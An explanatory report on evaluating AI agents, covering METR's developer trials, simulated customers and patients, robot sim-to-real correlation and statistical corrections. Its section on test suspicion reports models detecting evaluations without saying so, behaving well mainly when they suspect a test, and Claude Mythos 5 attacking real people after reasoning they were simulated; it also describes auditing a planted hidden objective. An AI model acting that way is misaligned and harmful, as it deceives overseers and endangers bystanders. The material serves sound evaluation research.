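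Because the history is real, models seem much less likely to realise they are in a simulation, at least for the first few turns. Repetition also makes the result more precise, though 25 attempts is still few. A model that would play the song 11% of the time would refuse all 25 requests in about 5% of such tests (0.89²⁵).

Events after the copy starts are no longer real outcomes. A program can check whether the agent played the song, but no real listener hears it or turns it off. The method works best for questions about the agent's next action. It can't show whether a discount would bring a customer back next month, because a simulated customer would have to make that decision.

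### METR's trial of AI and programmers

The shops had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much a human manager would have lost. METR's trial of AI tools for programmers, run from February to June 2025, had one. Experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. Without random assignment, they might have saved AI for the easy tasks, which would have made it look better than it is.

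According to METR's (2026) summary, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research* that the developers believed AI had made them faster. This is a strong argument for outcome grades, because the developers had done the work themselves and knew it well, yet misjudged even the direction of the effect.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

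| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| The 10 who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| The 47 newly recruited | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include the possibility of no change. Bowley criticises posts that presented the 18% as METR's finding of a productivity boost. METR says the data are only very weak evidence of how much more AI now helps, mainly because of who and what was missing from the trial.

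Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The total falls from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it. The measured saving is then only 7%, even though METR assigns every submitted task at random and times it correctly.

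A re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing work. Its estimate rose from a 6% speedup across the whole sample to 20%, but only under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large benefits. The 20% is better read as a sign of how much speedup selection could hide than as a measurement.

There were other problems besides selection. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others said that the finished code differed in quality depending on whether they had used AI, which completion times don't show. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the newer data suggest a material speedup but that this method has become unreliable. METR is considering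 shorter and better-paid trials, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

### How many outcomes an evaluator needs

Random variation can hide a small improvement. Suppose a shop wants to know whether a new model raises the share of customers who come back from *p*₁ = 50% to *p*₂ = 52%. The usual standards allow a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and require 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. These standards correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of customers needed in each group:

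*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

The shop therefore needs about 19,600 customers in total. A navigation app might have that many users in a few minutes, but the Stockholm café, at ten purchases a day, would need more than five years. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take fewer than 400 customers per group, because the required number depends on the square of the difference. Simulated trials can reduce the need for real ones only if the evaluator knows how the two are related.

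Models change much faster than this. Andon Labs replaced the café's model within months of opening, and by December it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra in other businesses. Some outcomes take a long time to appear, no matter how many customers a business has. For example, a company may not learn for years whether a contract written by AI holds up in court.

Waiting for outcomes also means letting failures affect people. During Project Vend, Claude for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. In San Francisco, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Such safeguards protect staff, but they also mean that the outcome no longer depends only on the AI. An evaluator would want strong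 evidence from other kinds of tests before letting a system set drug doses for any patient.

### Choosing which outcome counts

The easiest outcomes to record are often poor measures of benefit. A company that rewards support chatbots for time spent chatting will prefer one that takes ten messages to fix a problem over one that fixes it in a single message. In the happy-hour episode, a customer had persuaded the agent to include a "trust" score and a "business" score in every message. According to Andon Labs, the agent seemed far more focused on these scores than on profit.

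Code output has the same weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He estimates that researchers' total output more than doubled, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

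Even grading a business by its profit can reward the wrong thing. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and ran from November 30 without human help.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
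|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by profit because it spent little, and an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. Claude would have won by number of sales. The accounts show how much each business sold and lost, but someone still has to choose between those measures and decide when to stop counting. One of Claude's businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177 after 77 hours, with more than three weeks left until Christmas.

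## What synthetic environments can establish about a deployment

Most evidence about an AI system before its release comes from synthetic environments, because real outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, and waiting for them can hurt people. How far to trust that evidence depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Suppose an agent that handles refunds succeeds in 800 of 1,000 simulated conversations. One of those successes is enough to conclude that it can process a refund. But the result supports the conclusion that it will succeed with 80% of real customers only if the simulated conversations match the real ones in everything that affects success.

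| Conclusion about the refund agent | Does simulation alone support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can process a refund | Yes | One genuine success is enough |
| It fails when a customer gives the wrong order number | Yes, under the conditions of the test | The evaluator can repeat the failure |
| Wrong order numbers cause the failures | Yes, in the test world | The evaluator can change the number and nothing else |
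| The latest update broke something | Yes | The old version passes the same tests that the new one fails |
| It will succeed with 80% of customers | No | Real customers may be easier or harder to serve |
| It reveals private data less than once in 1,000 conversations | No | The simulation may lack the situations that cause this |
| It will never reveal private data | No | Passing tests can't rule out a failure somewhere else |

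A failure in simulation doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Comparing two versions of an agent is safer than predicting its success rate in deployment, because both versions face the same simulator. If the simulated customers are too easy to please, they are too easy for both versions, so a drop from 80% to 60% after an update still means the update did damage. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the update was harmless. If the update made the agent rude but the simulated customers never take offence, the rudeness won't lower the score.

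Rare failures are the hardest to estimate. If 10,000 independent simulated conversations contain no leak of private data, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the leak rate in the simulation is below about 0.03%, since 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But if 1% of real customers paste in an email thread containing other people's details, and the agent leaks something in a fifth of those conversations, the real leak rate is at least 0.2%, or one conversation in 500. If no simulated customer pastes in such a thread, another million simulated conversations wouldn't reveal these leaks.

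### Four premises

Someone who uses the simulated 80% as a forecast for real customers relies on four premises:

1. The test requires the same skill as the job.
2. The test tasks resemble the real ones, including how often each kind comes up.
3. People and other systems react to the agent as the simulated ones do.
4. The agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

If all four premises held exactly, the forecast would differ from the true value only by chance, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 conversations. Running more simulations shrinks that margin but doesn't correct the error caused by a false premise. Researchers have tested the premises by running the same systems in both settings, and the gaps they found are often much larger than 2.5 points.

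### Medical knowledge without medical help

A test that requires a different skill from the job lacks construct validity, and medical advice shows how easily this can happen. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a patient's symptoms and imagined having them, then chose a service, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

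The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to look for help however they normally would, which mostly meant searching the web. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

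People who used a chatbot chose the right service about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

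A second loss came at the end, when many participants left out of their answers a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only 34% of these were relevant, and participants weren't much better at picking out the right ones. The scoring may exaggerate the gap between people and models, because an answer passed if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

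Scores on exam questions didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The questions did measure the models' medical knowledge, but a patient also needs a chatbot to ask about missing symptoms and make its most important suggestion stand out.

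The researchers collected their data in late 2024. Current models may be better at both, but higher exam scores alone would be poor evidence of improvement.

### Code written for a test and code from real projects

A test can require the right skill and still use unusual tasks. ClassEval asks models to write Python classes, which are bundles of related data and functions. People wrote its 100 tasks for the benchmark. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) compared it with 400 classes from real open-source projects. Seven models got 84% to 89% right on the synthetic tasks and 25% to 34% on the real ones.

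Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the result. Half of the real classes came from a well-known collection that the models had probably seen in training, and half came from projects created after March 31, 2025, which they couldn't have seen. The models did about equally well on both halves.

The models mostly made mistakes in logic on synthetic tasks. On real classes, their code more often tried to use a part of an object that didn't exist, or a value of the wrong type. These errors are easy to make without seeing the rest of the project. For example, one class in the collection contains a method that just calls `get_domain()`, a function defined elsewhere. The model gets only a skeleton of the class, with its method names and any descriptions the programmer wrote. An expert given only that skeleton might not guess that the function exists.

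The gap of at least 50 points therefore reflects both a lack of skill and a lack of information. When descriptions were incomplete, showing the models similar code from other projects raised their scores by 4 to 7 points. A coding agent that can open the project's files would have much more information, so the scores of 25% to 34% don't predict how well it would do. Nor do the scores of 84% to 89%, because the synthetic classes rarely depend on anything outside themselves.

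### Simulated customers and real ones

Customer-service agent benchmarks such as τ-bench usually have a language model play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent, tasks and scoring the same. They also tried 31 language models in the customer's role.

The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Differences in how the human and simulated customers wrote may explain the gap.

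| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o as customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| were short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| were polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| expressed uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switched to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode" for agents. A simulated customer tends to open with a full name, an email address and an order number. A person is more likely to say they need help with a return under "Sarah" and leave the agent to ask for the rest. When the agent makes a mistake, people sometimes get angry, while simulated customers often politely try something else.

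More capable models weren't reliably more realistic at playing customers. The agent scored lower with four smaller models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for their role, so the lower scores aren't evidence of a tougher test. An agent's success rate with such a simulator could match its rate with people even if many of its failures wouldn't happen with real customers.

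Telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave didn't help either. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, some features of its messages became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with real people.

The people also disagreed with the benchmark's program about which conversations had succeeded. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program isn't necessarily wrong in all these cases, since customers can't see the database it checks, but its score doesn't measure customer satisfaction.

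#### A good average with bad parts

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that even an accurate average can mislead. The researchers chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench based on how often an agent built on GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts with simulated customers. To vary the difficulty, they took three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the simulated average was 50% by design. They then had people in four countries do the same tasks with the agent.

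| Participants in the United States | Success with people | Average gap from simulation at each level |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.2% | 15.1 points |
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average was off by less than a point, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Across all American participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks where it had scored 0% with simulated customers, and on only 39.0% of the tasks where it had scored 60% with them.

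Some of these errors may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 30%, it will fail all five attempts about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The tasks chosen for scoring 0% therefore include some where the agent was just unlucky, and it would tend to score higher on these in any second test, even with simulated customers. Repeating the simulation on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap is due to luck.

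The two groups of speakers drew from the same 18 tasks, so luck in choosing tasks can't explain the difference between the groups. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not have known that its agent served one group worse.

The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. With the same agent on all 115 shopping tasks, success was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. An evaluator who changed the simulator between two tests could mistake the difference for progress by the agent.

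#### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with a language model playing each patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Worse, their results didn't show which scenarios real people would find difficult. For each extra 10 points that simulated patients scored on a scenario, real people scored an estimated 0.1 to 1.7 points lower, depending on the chatbot. With only ten scenarios these estimates are imprecise, but none suggests that simulated patients' scores are useful for predicting real people's scores.

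The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right service either in all ten attempts or in none. Real people given the same scenario described it in different ways and reached different decisions. A test of a public medical service needs to capture this variety.

### Robots and reliable simulation

Simulation has predicted real results much better in some areas of robotics. A robot policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the box", into movements. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulations from short videos of real rooms and tested several policies in six pairs of real and simulated settings.

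The Pearson correlation *r* between the real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 across the six settings, and the lowest was 0.81. An *r* of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Libero, an older synthetic benchmark, matched real performance poorly. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although some were good on a real robot and others were bad.

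Even with realistic images, the simulation could rank the policies reliably only after they had a little extra training on simulated scenes, to adapt them to differences such as missing shadows. Too much of this training made the predictions worse again. The training used separate scenes and tasks, so the policies weren't trained on the ones in the test.

Video-generating models can now replace the physics software. In December 2025, Jain and colleagues found that one openly available model often hallucinated when the robot touched an object, and that it ranked the policies wrongly. By July 2026, *RoboWorld* had reported a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies between scores in its video-based simulator and a leaderboard of real-robot tests. The simulated test took about 100 hours on one high-end processor.

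Simulated scores can be inaccurate even when they correlate perfectly with real ones. If three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in reality and 80%, 85% and 90% in simulation, *r* is exactly 1. A developer could rely on the simulation to choose the best policy but would underestimate its failure rate, which is 10% in simulation and 30% in reality.

How well a simulator ranks policies can also depend on what the evaluator changes in the scene. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real robots, using five policies and nine tasks. It reports the Spearman rank correlation,

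ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *n* is the number of policies and *d* is the difference between a policy's real and simulated rank.

| Simulator | Lighting and image changes | Layout changes | Reworded instructions | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

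When the lighting or images changed, the real order of the five policies, labeled A to E, was E, C, A, D, B from best to worst, but VLA-Arena ranked them C, B, A, E, D. The rank differences are 3 for E, 1 for C, 0 for A, 1 for D and 3 for B. Their squares add up to 20, so the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. With reworded instructions, the same simulator put all five policies in the right order. An evaluator therefore can't certify VLA-Arena as generally good or bad at predicting real results.

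With only five policies, a random order would reach a ρ of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time, so the individual figures in the table are rough. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had only five real trials per task and type of change.

Robot tasks are easier to simulate than customer service in one respect, because the simulation doesn't have to imitate customers who lose patience or leave out their order numbers. But Jain and colleagues mostly tested rigid objects, and they warn that soft materials and complicated contact remain hard to simulate, which fits Lee's comparison of walking and hammering. A high correlation for moving blocks and bananas is therefore weak evidence about folding shirts.

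### Models that suspect a test

A simulation could reproduce the tasks and customers perfectly and still mislead if the model behaves differently because it detects signs of a test. Companies report on this in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model's written output is therefore a poor guide to whether it has detected signs of a test.

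Anthropic also looks for such suspicions in a model's internal activity. cheema (2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the audit transcripts, an AI judge found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on behaviour.

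The effect could be large. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise. The evaluator would observe misbehaviour in 1% of all tests. If the model never suspected a test in real use, and behaved there as it does in the tests it doesn't recognise, it would misbehave 5% of the time.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse if it concludes that no real people can get hurt. This happened in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test during a security evaluation by the AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations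 where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. A model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may behave the same way in real use. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is much weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

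An evaluator could estimate how obvious signs of a test affect a model's behavior by giving it matched tasks with and without them. Andon Labs' copies of real businesses could supply the tasks without such signs.

### Flaws that the evaluator planted

Evaluators can also create a flaw in a model on purpose to test whether their methods would detect a dangerous one. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, failed.

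Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know what they trained it to do, so this kind of test has something close to an answer key. The result shows that auditors can find a planted objective, and it suggests that access to more than the model's replies helps. It doesn't measure how likely auditors are to find a flaw that nobody planted.

Evaluators can use planted flaws to estimate how many natural flaws remain, but the estimate depends on how easy natural flaws are to find compared with planted ones, which the planted flaws can't show. Suppose auditors find 9 of 10 planted flaws and also discover 18 natural ones. If natural flaws are as likely to be found as planted ones, there were about 18/0.9 = 20 of them, and about 2 remain. If they are only half as likely to be found, there were about 18/0.45 = 40, and about 22 remain.

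Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. A researcher who plants an objective usually has a clear description of it and training data written to produce it. A flaw that arises by accident may come from thousands of unrelated examples, appear only in certain situations, and have no simple description for the auditors to discover. Some natural flaws will be easier to find because they show up in ordinary use. Planting several kinds of flaws, including some that arise indirectly from flawed training rewards, would make the estimate less dependent on any one kind.

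### Comparing synthetic data with real records

If simulated tasks may differ from real ones, an evaluator can try to measure the difference. Companies often want to test agents on synthetic records because the real ones contain private information or are too few. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, propose a set of measurements for such records, which include users' requests, the software tools an agent should call and its final answers. The measurements cover three properties:

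- Validity is the share of records in which the tool calls or the answer accomplish what the user asked for.
- Fidelity is how closely the synthetic records resemble the real ones.
- Diversity is how much the synthetic records differ from one another.

One measure of fidelity compares how often each tool appears. Suppose three tools appear in a shop's real and synthetic records in these proportions.

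| Tool | Real records | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 60% | 40% |
| Issue a refund | 30% | 40% |
| Cancel an order | 10% | 20% |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, or (20 + 10 + 10)/2 = 20 percentage points, so a fifth of the synthetic tool calls would have to change to match the real proportions. Another measure is which tool follows which, since two sets of records could have the same proportions even if refunds come before order lookups in only one of them.

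The most direct way to compare a synthetic set with a real one is to run several agents on both. If the agents' success rates and ranking are similar on the two sets, the synthetic set is a reasonable substitute, at least for agents like those. Wang and colleagues find that no single measure is enough. For example, a data set that repeats one realistic request a thousand times has perfect validity if the agent's reference answer is right, but it has almost no diversity.

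The right balance between diversity and faithfulness to real use depends on the evaluator's purpose. To estimate an average success rate, an evaluator wants the same mix of requests as in real use. To look for failures, they may add strange and difficult requests, which makes the data more diverse but less faithful.

These measurements have three main weaknesses. A language model judges validity by default, so its errors affect the result. A new product has no real records to compare with, and records from an old product may be out of date as soon as customers learn what the new agent can do. Finally, to test their measurements, Wang and colleagues used three existing benchmarks in place of real records. They showed that damaging the data in known ways changes the measurements, but nobody has yet linked a good result to success in a deployment.

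### Correcting a simulation with real trials

Another approach accepts that the simulator is wrong and measures by how much. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. The evaluator runs many simulated trials, then repeats a random sample of them in reality under the same conditions. The estimate of real performance is

average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials.

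For example, suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 58 times in simulation and 50 times in reality. The real success rate is 8 percentage points lower in the paired trials, so the corrected estimate is 52%.

The benefit depends on how often the two results agree. Suppose the real success rate is about 50%. With 100 real trials alone, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. Suppose also that the real and simulated results agree in 90% of pairs and that disagreements are equally common in both directions. The difference is then 0 in 90% of pairs, +1 in 5% and −1 in 5%, so its variance is 0.1. If there are enough simulated trials to make their own error negligible, the standard error falls to √(0.1/100), or about 3.2 points. Without a simulator, the evaluator would need 250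 real trials to get the same precision.

If the results agree only 60% of the time, the variance is 0.4 and the standard error rises to 6.3 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulation. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the simulated results a weight λ:

λ × (average of all simulated results) + average of (real − λ × simulated) in the paired trials.

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 uses only the real trials. In this example, the best λ equals the correlation between the paired results, which is 0.8 when they agree 90% of the time and 0.2 when they agree 60% of the time.

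| Agreement in the paired trials | Standard error with full weight | Standard error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 75% | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 60% | 6.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Real trials alone | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |

A poor simulator therefore doesn't have to do harm, but it saves hardly any real trials.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used the full-weight version with real robots. They trained one policy only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, then tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 more in simulation, the range of plausible values for the policy's average score was 14% narrower than with the real trials alone. By their estimate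 of the trials saved, matching this precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more effort on the real robot.

For a second policy, the researchers started the objects in four positions, one of which was much harder than the others. The correlation was 0.59, and the method again saved over 20% of the real trials. When they left out the hard position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no real trials. The simulation results separated the hard position from the easier ones but didn't predict the small differences among the easier ones. The simulator's usefulness therefore depended on which starting positions were included, even with the same robot, policy and software.

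More simulation can't remove the remaining uncertainty, because the correction comes from the paired trials. When Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated trials to 50,000, the improvement levelled off within the first 5,000.

The method also requires the real trials to be a random sample of the conditions that matter. A sample of toy kitchen items supports an estimate only for similar objects, not for everything in a kitchen. For a customer-service agent, the evaluator would have to give the same requests to real and simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar approach without the formula. They suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

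Paired trials are little help with rare failures. If a failure happens once in 1,000 conversations, there is about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that 100 paired conversations won't include it. The simulator may produce the failure more often, but the evaluator would have almost no evidence for correcting the simulated rate.

A correction averaged across groups can also be wrong for every one of them. In the experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the correction for all American participants would be −4.8 points, from a simulated 50% to a real 45.2%. It would be +0.6 points for speakers of Standard American English and −10.6 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that wants to know how well its agent serves each group needs paired trials with people from that group.
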